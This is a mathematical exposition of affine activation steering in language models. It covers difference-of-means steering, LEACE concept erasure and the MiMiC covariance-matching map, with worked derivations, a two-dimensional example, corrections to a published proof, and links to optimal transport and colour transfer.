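# Matching the mean and covariance of activations in affine steering

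## Activations, concept classes and the step from erasing a concept to steering it

Affine steering changes a language model's behavior while it runs, without retraining it. It replaces the vector $h$ that a chosen layer computes with $Wh + b$, which the remaining layers then process. The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ are the same for every text. Researchers have used the method to make models write less toxic text and to make predictions about people depend less on their gender.

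In *MiMiC*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) choose $W$ and $b$ to give the vectors of one class of text, say toxic, the same mean and covariance as those of another, say non-toxic, while moving them as little as possible. The usual practice is to match only the mean, so their map is interesting for what matching the covariance adds.

### Activations and the shape of a class

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector for each token, called the activation, which represents that token in its context. The vector's dimension, $D$, is 768 in a small model such as BERT-base and several thousand in larger ones. Singh and colleagues represent a whole text by the activation at its last token, because in a model that processes text from left to right, only that activation can depend on every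 token in the text.

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) treats editing activations as a way of adapting a model, alongside fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, and prompting, which changes its input. An activation edit is easy to undo, because switching it off restores the original model. A map as simple as an affine one could work because of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept such as sentiment or truthfulness corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Ostermann and colleagues rely on a weaker claim, that approximate linear structure is common and stable enough for interventions to have predictable effects, even if the hypothesis does not hold for every concept and every layer.

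Now collect the activations of many toxic texts and many non-toxic ones. The toxic texts are the source class, whose activations the map will change, and the non-toxic texts are the target class, which the changed activations should come to resemble. Each class is a cloud of points in $D$ dimensions. Its mean ($\mu_s$ for the source, $\mu_t$ for the target) is the centre of the cloud. Its covariance is a $D \times D$ matrix,

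$$\Sigma_s = \mathbb{E}\big[(h-\mu_s)(h-\mu_s)^\top \mid \text{source}\big],$$

and likewise $\Sigma_t$ for the target. The diagonal entries give the variance of each coordinate, and the others record which coordinates rise and fall together. One can picture the covariance as an ellipsoid around the centre, long in the directions where texts of the class differ a lot from one another and short where they hardly differ, with a tilt wherever coordinates are correlated. With $D = 768$ the mean consists of 768 numbers and the covariance of 295,296 distinct ones, so there is a great deal more to estimate.

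The mean and covariance determine a Gaussian distribution, but not other distributions. For example, a ring or a pair of separate clumps can have the same mean and covariance as a round blob.

An affine map sends the mean $\mu_s$ to $W\mu_s + b$ and the covariance $\Sigma_s$ to $W\Sigma_s W^\top$. The new covariance does not depend on $b$, so adding a constant vector moves the ellipsoid without changing its shape or tilt, which only $W$ can change.

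### Steering by a difference of means

The common method keeps $W$ as the identity matrix and adds a multiple of the difference in means, $\delta = \mu_t - \mu_s$. The map is $h \mapsto h + \alpha\delta$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Mean matching is the case $\alpha = 1$, which makes the source mean equal to the target mean.

Methods in this family differ mostly in how they estimate the direction and where they add it. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) compares the best-known ones. Activation Addition subtracts the activations of one prompt from those of a contrasting prompt and adds the result at a single token position. Contrastive Activation Addition averages such differences over many pairs and adds the average at every position the model generates. Inference-Time Intervention works inside individual attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information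 between tokens) and is meant to make the model more truthful. The added vector is the same for every text, but, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out, its effect depends on the activation it is added to and on what the later layers compute from the sum.

A post on the blog of the research group EleutherAI gives a worst-case argument for steering along $\delta$. The labels may be imperfect, so the concept the model uses may be related to "toxic" as the annotators understood it but not identical. The argument assumes only that the model computes its concept as a linear function of the activations, and that this function predicts the annotators' labels better than a constant guess would. The function's weights must then have a positive inner product with $\delta$. A step along $\delta$ therefore moves the output of every such function in the intended direction, whichever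 one the model uses, and no other direction has a better guaranteed effect per unit of movement.

The guarantee covers only the direction, and a class mean contains everything the texts of the class have in common, wanted or not. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately drew about 90 per cent of the training texts from one cluster of topics, then steered with a plain difference of means, measured from the average of all the class means. The resulting vector pointed largely along the topic (a cosine similarity of 0.849), and its score on AxBench, a benchmark for steering, fell from 0.565 with balanced topics to 0.306. The same problem must affect covariances. If the toxic texts in a dataset cover a narrower range of subjects than the non-toxic ones, their covariances will differ for that reason too, and a map that matches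 the covariances will copy the difference.

### Linear guardedness and LEACE

The theory behind covariance matching grew out of work on concept erasure, which aims to alter activations so that nobody can recover some attribute from them, typically gender or race. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) formally defines an attribute as guarded against a family of classifiers if none of them predicts it from the activations noticeably better than a classifier that ignores the activations.

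In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) define linear guardedness as the condition that, for every convex loss function, no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor. Cross-entropy, the loss that logistic regression minimises, is convex. They prove that linear guardedness holds if and only if the class means are equal.

One half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality, which implies that any linear predictor's expected loss is at least the loss it would have if each activation were replaced by its class mean. If all the class means are equal, the predictor would then give the same output for every text, so it can do no better than a constant predictor.

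For the other half, we assume that the means differ and start from the best constant predictor under cross-entropy. If we add a small linear term along $\delta$ to its logit, the loss initially falls at the rate $p(1-p)\lVert\delta\rVert^2$, where $p$ is the share of texts in the target class. This rate is positive whenever $\delta$ is not zero, so some non-constant predictor does better than every constant one.

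The restriction to convex loss matters because a linear classifier can still beat chance when the class means are equal. Suppose one class takes the values −1, −1 and 2 on a line, and the other takes 1, 1 and −2. Both average zero, so the classes are linearly guarded, and logistic regression will predict the same probability for every point. Yet a threshold at zero classifies four of the six points correctly. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, a study of shared medical-image data, He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that a linear score can also still rank one class above the other when their means are equal. They add that an eraser equalises the means only on the sample used to fit it, so the means may differ again on new data.

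LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the affine map that achieves linear guardedness at the lowest average squared change to the activations. Write $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ for the mean and covariance of all the activations, both classes pooled, and assume that $\Sigma$ has an inverse. With two classes the map is

$$r(h) = h - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta .$$

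The fraction is a linear score for how far an activation lies towards the target side, and the map subtracts $\delta$ times this score. The score is $1-p$ at the target mean and $-p$ at the source mean, so the map sends both means to $\mu$.

The inverse covariance keeps the change small. Projecting each activation perpendicularly onto the plane at right angles to $\delta$ would also make the means equal, but it generally moves the activations further. Belrose and colleagues rescale the pooled activations until they have the same variance in every direction, project them perpendicularly, and then undo the rescaling. The resulting projection is oblique in the original space. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) shows that the cruder method of removing the component of $h$ along a unit steering vector is the special case in which the activations already have mean zero and their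 coordinates are uncorrelated with equal variance.

### From erasing to steering

Erasure suits a fairness problem, such as predicting a person's occupation from a biography without using gender. A representation in which no linear classifier can find gender is close to what that task needs. Toxicity is different because the problem is what the model writes. Singh and colleagues observe that a model that cannot distinguish toxic from non-toxic text may still write toxic text. Erasure makes the two classes look alike without specifying which should move toward the other. The condition that their means be equal would hold just as well if every non-toxic activation moved to the toxic mean.

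With equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic texts, LEACE moves the non-toxic activations only half the distance towards the toxic ones on average, because the common mean lies midway between the classes. In *Least-squares concept erasure with oracle concept labels* (2023), another post on the EleutherAI blog, Nora Belrose derives a variant for when the class of every text is known in advance. For balanced classes, the smallest possible edit adds $\frac{1}{2}\delta$ to each source activation and subtracts $\frac{1}{2}\delta$ from each target activation. In detoxification, the subtraction is purely harmful because it moves non-toxic activations towards the toxic ones.

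Some indirect evidence suggests that a model's ability to recognise toxicity is worth keeping. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports that models trained on more toxic text became better at classifying toxic content and represented toxicity in a way less entangled with other features. They wrote more toxic text at first, but detoxification techniques worked better on them, at least until the share of toxic data grew too large. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) describes steering a small Gemma model away from toxic output and then questioning it about toxic concepts. It still answered coherently, except for particular toxic words that the steering had disturbed.

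Singh and colleagues define steering asymmetrically, applying the map only to source activations and leaving the target class fixed. The source class therefore has to move the whole distance. With balanced classes, mean matching produces an average squared movement of $\frac{1}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ over all texts, compared with $\frac{1}{4}\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ for the half-and-half edit with known labels. The extra movement seems acceptable because non-toxic text is left alone.

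A second drawback is that we must determine an activation's class before applying the map. An edit that depends on the class can also leave traces of that class in the edited data. Belrose warns of this for erasure with known labels. In preliminary experiments, networks trained from scratch on the edited data often became better at extracting the concept than networks trained on the original data. Belrose expects less trouble when the edited model is frozen and so can't adapt to the traces, as is normally the case in steering.

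Singh and colleagues posted their work in February 2024. Its first title was *MiMiC*, for "minimally modified counterfactuals", and its starting point was a counterfactual question: how would the activation of a text differ if one property of the text, such as the gender of the person it describes, had been different? The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML that July as *Representation Surgery*, and the authors revised it in June 2025. Two of them, Shauli Ravfogel and Ryan Cotterell, had also worked on LEACE, and they carried its method over. They pose steering as a least-squares problem: among all affine maps that make the source class agree with the target class in some stated respect, find the one with the smallest expected squared change to the source activations,

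$$\min_{W,\,b}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h - Wh - b\rVert^2 \mid \text{source}\big].$$

If the map must match only the mean, the solution is the familiar shift by $\delta$, which gives this common recipe a justification it had lacked. If the map must also match the covariance, the solution needs a matrix $W$ built from $\Sigma_s$ and $\Sigma_t$, and is called MiMiC.

After the plain shift, the two classes have the same mean, so by the theorem on linear guardedness they are already linearly guarded without solving the second problem. A non-linear classifier may still be able to tell them apart. Ravfogel and colleagues give an example with four clusters of equal size, one in each quadrant of a plane. One class occupies the upper right and lower left quadrants, and the other class occupies the remaining two. Both means are at the origin, so linear guardedness holds. But a classifier with four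 output labels, each with its own linear score, can identify the quadrant and therefore the class. The covariances also distinguish the classes, since the two coordinates are positively correlated in one and negatively correlated in the other.

It is less clear whether these differences matter inside a language model. The layers above the edit are non-linear and could in principle use them. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, stress that non-linear classifiers readily recover attributes from linearly erased activations. Belrose and colleagues suggest, however, that fundamentally non-linear methods may be unnecessary for erasing a concept from a network, because networks seem to encode features in linear subspaces. If equal means already prevent every linear classifier from recovering the concept, it is unclear what matching the covariance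 adds.

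## Deriving the mean shift and the covariance-matching map

Singh and colleagues minimise the same quantity in both of their problems, so adding the covariance constraint can't lower the minimum. The derivation shows how much the constraint raises it. It also shows that a great many maps satisfy the constraint, including some that would scramble the activations.

A two-dimensional example makes the algebra easier to follow. Let

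$$\mu_s=\begin{pmatrix}0\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad \mu_t=\begin{pmatrix}3\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad \Sigma_s=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad \Sigma_t=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two coordinates of the source activations are uncorrelated, with variances of 4 and 1. The target mean is three units to the right of the source mean. The target coordinates each have a variance of 2, and their correlation is 0.5.

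### Matching the mean only

The constraint is $W\mu_s+b=\mu_t$, so once we choose $W$, the vector $b$ has to be $\mu_t-W\mu_s$. With $\delta=\mu_t-\mu_s$ as before, the change to a single activation is then

$$Wh+b-h=\delta+(W-I)(h-\mu_s).$$

The first term is the same for every activation, and the second averages to zero over the source class. When we square the length and take the average, the cross term drops out:

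$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert Wh+b-h\rVert^2\mid\text{source}\big]=\lVert\delta\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\big[(W-I)\Sigma_s(W-I)^\top\big].$$

The trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) is the average squared length of $(W-I)(h-\mu_s)$. This average cannot be negative, and it is zero when $W=I$. So the best map is $h\mapsto h+\delta$, which moves each activation by a squared distance of $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$, or 9 in the example.

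If the source activations vary in every direction, so that $\Sigma_s$ has full rank, the identity is the only solution. Otherwise the solutions are $W=I+X(I-P)$, where $X$ is any matrix and $P$ is the orthogonal projection onto the directions in which the source activations vary. (Singh and colleagues print the factors $X$ and $I-P$ in the opposite order, which does not in general give a solution.) All of these solutions map the source activations identically, because $h-\mu_s$ has no component outside those directions. They can map an activation from new text differently if it has such a component, and there the identity is the obvious choice because it adds nothing to the shift. This case arises in practice because a covariance estimated from $D$ or fewer texts never has full rank.

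Singh and colleagues reach the same result with Lagrange multipliers. Their objective is convex in $W$ and $b$ and the mean constraint is linear, so any point that satisfies the first-order conditions is a global minimum. Those conditions reduce to $W\Sigma_s=\Sigma_s$.

At about the same time, Nora Belrose derived the closely related erasing edit on the EleutherAI blog, using a regression that predicts the activations from the class label. The residuals of this regression are the activations minus their class means, and they equal the edited activations up to a constant. Belrose also proves that the edit is the smallest possible under every weighted squared distance $v^\top Mv$ (with $M$ positive semidefinite). The same is true of the mean shift, because the trace above becomes $\operatorname{tr}[M(W-I)\Sigma_s(W-I)^\top]$, which is still zero at $W=I$. The mean shift therefore remains the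 best map however we stretch the coordinates of activation space, whereas the best covariance-matching map can change.

### Matching the covariance as well

The second problem adds the constraint $W\Sigma_sW^\top=\Sigma_t$. Singh and colleagues write it with the uncentred second moments $\mathbb{E}[hh^\top]$, but once the means agree the two versions are equivalent. They assume that both covariances have full rank. The solution is

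$$W=\Sigma_s^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_s^{1/2}\,\Sigma_t\,\Sigma_s^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Sigma_s^{-1/2},\qquad b=\mu_t-W\mu_s.$$

Here $\Sigma^{1/2}$ is the symmetric square root of $\Sigma$, the only symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues whose square is $\Sigma$. The matrix $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ is the inverse of $\Sigma^{1/2}$.

The proof begins with the cost. If we multiply out the trace in the earlier formula and replace $W\Sigma_sW^\top$ by $\Sigma_t$, as the constraint allows, we get

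$$\lVert\delta\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_s+\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_t-2\operatorname{tr}(W\Sigma_s).$$

Only the last term depends on $W$, so we need to maximize $\operatorname{tr}(W\Sigma_s)$. This trace is the sum, over all coordinates, of the covariance between a coordinate's values before and after the map. Among maps that give the source class the target's covariance, the one that changes the activations least is therefore the one that keeps them most closely aligned with their original values.

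We also need to know which matrices satisfy the constraint. Given such a $W$, define $Q=\Sigma_t^{-1/2}\,W\,\Sigma_s^{1/2}$. Then

$$QQ^\top=\Sigma_t^{-1/2}\,W\Sigma_sW^\top\,\Sigma_t^{-1/2}=\Sigma_t^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_t\,\Sigma_t^{-1/2}=I,$$

so $Q$ is orthogonal, meaning that it is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Solving for $W$ gives

$$W=\Sigma_t^{1/2}\,Q\,\Sigma_s^{-1/2},$$

and conversely every orthogonal $Q$ produces a $W$ that meets the constraint. In two dimensions this leaves one angle to choose, plus the option of a reflection. In 768 dimensions $W$ has 589,824 entries and the constraint supplies 295,296 equations, which leaves 294,528 degrees of freedom. The covariances determine only about half of the map.

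The objective determines the rest. Write $K=\Sigma_s^{1/2}\Sigma_t^{1/2}$. Because the trace of a product does not change when we move a factor from one end to the other,

$$\operatorname{tr}(W\Sigma_s)=\operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma_s^{1/2}W\Sigma_s^{1/2}\big)=\operatorname{tr}(KQ).$$

Now take the singular value decomposition $K=USV^\top$, in which $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $S$ is diagonal. Its entries $s_1,\dots,s_D$ are positive because $K$ has an inverse. With $R=V^\top QU$, which is again orthogonal,

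$$\operatorname{tr}(KQ)=\operatorname{tr}(SR)=\sum_i s_iR_{ii}.$$

No entry of an orthogonal matrix exceeds 1, so the sum is at most $s_1+\dots+s_D$. It reaches that value only if every $R_{ii}$ equals 1, which forces $R=I$ and hence $Q=VU^\top$.

This $Q$ yields the stated formula. Substituting it gives $\Sigma_s^{1/2}W\Sigma_s^{1/2}=KQ=USU^\top$. This matrix is symmetric with positive eigenvalues, and its square is $US^2U^\top=KK^\top=\Sigma_s^{1/2}\Sigma_t\Sigma_s^{1/2}$, so it is the symmetric square root of $\Sigma_s^{1/2}\Sigma_t\Sigma_s^{1/2}$. Multiplying by $\Sigma_s^{-1/2}$ on both sides gives $W$, which is the only symmetric positive definite matrix that meets the constraint.

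The argument about the diagonal of $R$ is a slight extension of one that Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, give for the special case $\Sigma_t=I$. Bhatia, Jain and Lim (2017), in *On the Bures-Wasserstein distance between positive definite matrices*, prove the general case, for complex matrices too. They present it as an orthogonal Procrustes problem, which asks how close a rotation or reflection can bring one matrix to another:

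$$\min_Q\big\lVert\Sigma_s^{1/2}-\Sigma_t^{1/2}Q\big\rVert_F^2,$$

where the norm adds up the squares of all the entries. The minimum is exactly the cost of the map beyond $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$. The symmetric square roots are not essential here. *Adapted Optimal Transport between Filtered Gaussian Processes* (2026) states the same result with Cholesky factors, which are triangular matrices $L$ satisfying $LL^\top=\Sigma$. Any two such roots of a covariance differ only by an orthogonal matrix, and the minimisation absorbs it.

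### The map and its cost in the example

In the example $\Sigma_s^{1/2}=\operatorname{diag}(2,1)$, so

$$\Sigma_s^{1/2}\Sigma_t\Sigma_s^{1/2}=\begin{pmatrix}8&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}8&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}^{1/2}\approx\begin{pmatrix}2.786&0.486\\0.486&1.328\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying by $\Sigma_s^{-1/2}=\operatorname{diag}(\tfrac12,1)$ on both sides gives

$$W\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.697&0.243\\0.243&1.328\end{pmatrix},\qquad b=\begin{pmatrix}3\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

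The trace of $W\Sigma_s$ is about 4.114, so the expected squared displacement is $9+5+4-2\times4.114\approx9.771$. Matching the covariance adds 0.771, or about 9 per cent, to the 9 from the mean shift alone.

Because $W$ is symmetric, it stretches or shrinks the cloud along perpendicular axes without turning it. It scales the cloud by 1.41 along an axis at about 71 degrees to the first coordinate, and by 0.61 along the perpendicular axis. The activation $(2,0)$, which the plain shift would send to $(5,0)$, lands at about $(4.39,0.49)$. It moves a squared distance of 5.96, less than the shift's 9. But its mirror image $(-2,0)$ lands at $(1.61,-0.49)$ and moves a squared distance of 13.25, so the average of the two is about 9.60. In general, a matrix other than the identity moves some activations less than the shift would and others further, and squaring the distances makes the increases outweigh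 the decreases, which raises the average.

Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, work out two special cases that show when the extra distance from matching covariances matters. If the two covariances are equal, the formula gives $W=I$, so covariance matching is the same as the mean shift. If the clouds are round, with standard deviations $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_t$ in every direction, the map multiplies $h-\mu_s$ by $\sigma_t/\sigma_s$, which adds $D(\sigma_s-\sigma_t)^2$ to the mean squared distance that activations move. Small differences add up across the $D$ dimensions. With $D=768$, a difference of 0.1 between the standard deviations adds 7.68, almost as much as the mean shift contributes in the example.

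Abdullaev and colleagues conclude that steering by a difference of means implicitly assumes equal covariances. That is right if the goal is to turn one Gaussian distribution into another while moving activations as little as possible, an optimal transport problem with the same $W$ as its solution. But the least-squares argument for the shift holds for any pair of covariances, provided we only require the means to match. Unequal covariances are a reason to give up the plain shift only if matching them helps, which the derivation assumes.

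### Two errors in the published proof

Singh and colleagues' formula is correct, but their proof, in Appendix B of the paper's seventh version, contains two false claims. The first is that the problem is convex, so any solution of the first-order conditions must be a global minimum. They correctly note that $W\Sigma_sW^\top$ is a convex function of $W$ (in the matrix sense), but setting a convex function *equal* to something does not generally define a convex set. In one dimension the constraint is $w^2\sigma_s^2=\sigma_t^2$, which has solutions $w=\pm\sigma_t/\sigma_s$. Their midpoint, zero, is not a solution. The same happens in any dimension, because whenever $W$ satisfies the constraint, so does $-W$.

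The second claim, that the objective is irrelevant because "the constraints fully specify the solution", fails when $\Sigma_s=\Sigma_t=I$. The constraint becomes $WW^\top=I$, which every rotation satisfies. These rotations differ in the average squared change they add to that of the mean shift. The identity adds nothing, while in two dimensions a quarter turn adds 4 and a half turn adds 8. A half turn gives the class the right mean and covariance but moves every activation to the opposite side of the mean. In the thesis slides *Theoretical and Empirical advances in steering Neural Language Models*, Singh again takes $W$ directly from the constraint.

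It is possible to repair the published argument without abandoning its method. Setting the derivative with respect to $W$ to zero gives the condition

$$Z+Z^\top=I-W^{-1},$$

where $Z$ is the matrix of Lagrange multipliers for the covariance constraint. Singh and colleagues derive this equation and later use it to find $Z$. But the left side is symmetric, so $W$ has to be symmetric too, and that rules out nearly all of the maps that meet the constraint. The ones that remain correspond to the symmetric square roots of $\Sigma_s^{1/2}\Sigma_t\Sigma_s^{1/2}$. We obtain them by giving each $s_i$ a plus or a minus sign, and the cost of each candidate is

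$$\lVert\delta\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_s+\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_t-2\sum_i(\pm s_i).$$

The orthogonal matrices form a closed and bounded set, so a minimum exists, and it must be the candidate with all signs positive.

In the example, $s_1\approx2.934$ and $s_2\approx1.181$, so there are four candidates, with objective values 9.771, 14.495, 21.505 and 26.229. The candidate with value 14.495 is a local minimum. It involves a reflection, which no gradual change of $W$ can remove while the covariances still match. A convex problem cannot have a local minimum worse than the global one, so this problem is not convex.

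Someone who only wants to use the formula needs this derivation only to check an implementation. A natural check is to compute $W\Sigma_sW^\top$ and compare it with $\Sigma_t$. This catches misprints: one line in Singh and colleagues' proof swaps the source and target covariances, and the appendix of Abdullaev and colleagues once gives the last factor as $\Sigma_s^{1/2}$ instead of $\Sigma_s^{-1/2}$. However, every choice of $Q$ passes this check, including those that turn the cloud upside down, so one also has to confirm that $W$ is symmetric and has positive eigenvalues.

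### Whitening and recolouring

The expression $\Sigma_t^{1/2}\,Q\,\Sigma_s^{-1/2}$ describes a procedure in three steps. Multiplying by $\Sigma_s^{-1/2}$ *whitens* the centred source activations, which means that it makes them uncorrelated with unit variance. The cloud is now round, so $Q$ can turn it without altering its covariance. Multiplying by $\Sigma_t^{1/2}$ then *recolours* it with the covariance of the target. The simplest choice is to skip the turn and set $Q=I$. This gives

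$$W=\Sigma_t^{1/2}\,\Sigma_s^{-1/2}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.683&0.366\\0.183&1.366\end{pmatrix},$$

which also matches the covariance exactly but costs 9.804 instead of 9.771.

Leaving out the rotation $Q$ makes the map change the activations more, because the two square roots stretch the cloud along different axes and the product of two such stretches contains a rotation. In the example, that rotation is about 5.1 degrees clockwise, and the optimal $Q$ cancels it with an equal counterclockwise rotation. If $\Sigma_s$ and $\Sigma_t$ have the same principal axes, the product contains no rotation and the two maps coincide. This happens in Kessy and colleagues' case, where the target covariance is the identity, so multiplying by $\Sigma_s^{-1/2}$ changes a dataset less than any other way of whitening it.

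The difference is slight here because the clouds are only mildly elongated, but it can be much bigger. Suppose the source has variances 100 and 1, and the target is the same ellipse turned by 45 degrees. The mean squared displacement then exceeds that of the shift alone by 81 for whitening and recolouring, and by 56.4 for the best map.

A method of this type was already well known in machine learning before anyone applied it to steering. *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation* (Sun, Feng and Saenko, 2015) presents CORAL, a method for training a classifier on labelled images from one source, such as product photographs, and using it on unlabelled images from another, such as webcam pictures. CORAL whitens the features of the labelled images, recolours them with the covariance of the unlabelled images' features, and then trains the classifier on the result. It takes four lines of Matlab,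 and with 4,096 features per image it ran in under a minute on a laptop.

CORAL minimises the mismatch between the covariances, $\lVert W\Sigma_sW^\top-\Sigma_t\rVert_F^2$, with no term for how far the features move. Every $Q$ brings that mismatch to zero, so the objective of Sun and colleagues does not favour $Q=I$ over a half turn. The choice must still matter for their purpose, because each training image keeps its label when its features move, and a half turn would move the images of one category to where the other dataset has images of different categories. Setting $Q=I$ is a sensible default and usually close to the least movement, but the derivation does not require it.

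Sun and colleagues store each example as a row and multiply by the matrices from the right, so whitening is written first in their formula and last in the one above. The convention makes no difference for a symmetric $W$, but $\Sigma_t^{1/2}\Sigma_s^{-1/2}$ is not symmetric, and its transpose does not match the covariance. They also add the identity matrix to both covariances for numerical stability, which makes the match approximate. In the two-dimensional example, the resulting variances would be 2.37 and 1.53 instead of 2 and 2. The error is unusually large in this example because the added variance is as large as one of the original variances. In their image experiments, varying the amount added from nothing to the full identity made little difference to performance.

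### Other maps that match the covariance, and one that does not

Colour transfer between photos illustrates the effect of $Q$. In *The Linear Monge-Kantorovitch Linear Colour Mapping for Example-Based Colour Transfer*, Pitié and Kokaram treat each pixel's red, green and blue values as a point in three dimensions, and give one image's points the mean and covariance of another's. They show that every linear solution has the form above with some orthogonal matrix in the middle, and that several published methods differ only in that matrix. Their proposed solution moves the colours least and has the same formula as MiMiC.

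One of the older methods uses Cholesky factors in place of symmetric square roots. Its result depends on the order of the coordinates, so an image stored as red, green, blue comes out differently from the same image stored as blue, green, red. In the two-dimensional example, the Cholesky map has a cost of 9.894 in the given order and 10.273 with the coordinates swapped.

| Map | Variances afterwards | Correlation afterwards | Average squared change |
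|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | 4 and 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Rescaling each coordinate | 2 and 2 | 0 | 9.515 |
| Covariance matching | 2 and 2 | 0.5 | 9.771 |
| Whitening and recolouring | 2 and 2 | 0.5 | 9.804 |
| Cholesky factors | 2 and 2 | 0.5 | 9.894 |
| Cholesky factors, coordinates swapped | 2 and 2 | 0.5 | 10.273 |
| Covariance matching with $W$ replaced by $-W$ | 2 and 2 | 0.5 | 26.229 |

On a photograph of a house with a lawn, Pitié and Kokaram found that the Cholesky method turned the grass violet. Whitening and recolouring removed the violet but left a trace of pink, which disappeared with the map of least change. This is one picture judged by eye. Still, all three results had exactly the same mean and covariance, so the discoloured grass must come from the choice of $Q$. Pitié and Kokaram explain the advantage of their map by a property that follows from $W$ being positive definite.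 For any two different points $h$ and $h'$,

$$(h-h')^\top W(h-h')>0,$$

so the map never reverses the direction from one point to another. In their application the brightest areas of a picture remain the brightest. The product $\Sigma_t^{1/2}\Sigma_s^{-1/2}$ can break this rule when the two clouds are very elongated along different axes.

The map in the second row of the table multiplies each coordinate by the ratio of the target's standard deviation to the source's, here $\sqrt{2/4}$ and $\sqrt{2/1}$, and ignores correlations, as some steering methods also do. It takes less computation than covariance matching because it matches only the variances. The correlation stays at zero when it should be 0.5. Pitié and Kokaram remark that its assumption that the coordinates are independent rarely holds for real images, and their result with it was poor.

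### How the answer depends on the units

The minimum in "least squared change" is relative to a way of measuring distance. Pitié and Kokaram point out that their map survives any rotation of the colour space: rotate both clouds, compute the map, rotate back, and the result is the same. A change of scale is another matter. Suppose that in the example we halve all values of the first coordinate, compute the covariance-matching map, and then return to the original units. We get

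$$W\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.664&0.486\\0.122&1.393\end{pmatrix}.$$

This map also gives the source class exactly the target's covariance. Among maps that do this, it moves activations by the smallest mean squared distance in the rescaled units. In the original units, however, the mean squared distance is 9.901, which is more than for plain whitening and recolouring. The mean shift is the same whichever units we use to derive it.

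For images, Pitié and Kokaram recommend measuring distance in CIELAB, a colour space in which distances correspond roughly to the differences people perceive, so that the smallest change in the numbers is close to the least visible change. Singh and colleagues use ordinary squared distance between activations. They want a small change so that the rest of a text's meaning survives, but squared distance measures only how far the activations move, and a small move in one direction may affect the later layers far more than a large move in another. The choice of distance matters more for the covariance-matching map than for the mean shift, because it determines $Q$, and with it nearly half of the map's degrees of freedom.

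## When the closed form is optimal, and what it guarantees

The derivation compared the covariance-matching map only with other affine maps, and it required only the right mean and covariance. A non-affine map might match both while moving the activations less, and two classes can still differ a great deal when their means and covariances agree. Both issues belong to the theory of optimal transport. Mathematicians in that field found the formula for $W$ in the early 1980s, about forty years before Singh and colleagues used it for steering.

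### Turning one distribution into another

Optimal transport began in the 18th century, when Gaspard Monge asked how to rearrange mass most efficiently. For activations, the task is to find a function that turns the source distribution into exactly the target distribution while moving activations the lowest average squared distance. Peyré (2025), in *Optimal and Diffusion Transports in Machine Learning*, points out that such a function does not always exist. Suppose the source class has two texts and the target class has three, with equal weights within each class. A function sends each source text to one place, so it cannot reach all three targets. In the 20th century, Leonid Kantorovich solved this problem by letting a source activation divide its weight among several destinations. The result is a coupling, a joint distribution of source and target activations. The lowest average squared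 distance over all couplings is the squared 2-Wasserstein distance.

If both classes are Gaussian, this squared distance is

$$\lVert\delta\rVert^2+d_B^2(\Sigma_s,\Sigma_t),\qquad d_B^2(\Sigma_s,\Sigma_t)=\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_s+\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_t-2\operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma_s^{1/2}\Sigma_t\Sigma_s^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}.$$

The quantity $d_B$ is the Bures distance between the covariances. Matching the covariances as well as the means adds exactly $d_B^2$ to the mean squared displacement, or 0.771 in the two-dimensional example. The distance is zero only if the covariances are equal, and then the best map is the shift by $\delta$.

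### Three senses in which the map is optimal

Write $T(h)=Wh+b$ for the covariance-matching map, and assume that both covariances have inverses. Let $y$ be any random vector with mean $\mu_t$ and covariance $\Sigma_t$, paired with the source activation $h$ in any way at all. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert y-h\rVert^2=\lVert\delta\rVert^2+d_B^2(\Sigma_s,\Sigma_t)+\mathbb{E}\big[(y-T(h))^\top W^{-1}(y-T(h))\big].$$

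To prove this, set $x=h-\mu_s$ and $z=y-\mu_t$. The expectation on the right expands to $\operatorname{tr}(W^{-1}\Sigma_t)-2\,\mathbb{E}[x^\top z]+\operatorname{tr}(W\Sigma_s)$. Because $\Sigma_t=W\Sigma_sW$, both traces equal $\operatorname{tr}(W\Sigma_s)$, which is also the trace of the square root in the Bures formula. The left side is $\lVert\delta\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_s+\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_t-2\,\mathbb{E}[x^\top z]$, so the two sides agree. *Quadratic Wasserstein transport for elliptical distributions* (Ansari and Rüschendorf, 2026) uses an equivalent identity for a narrower class of distributions.

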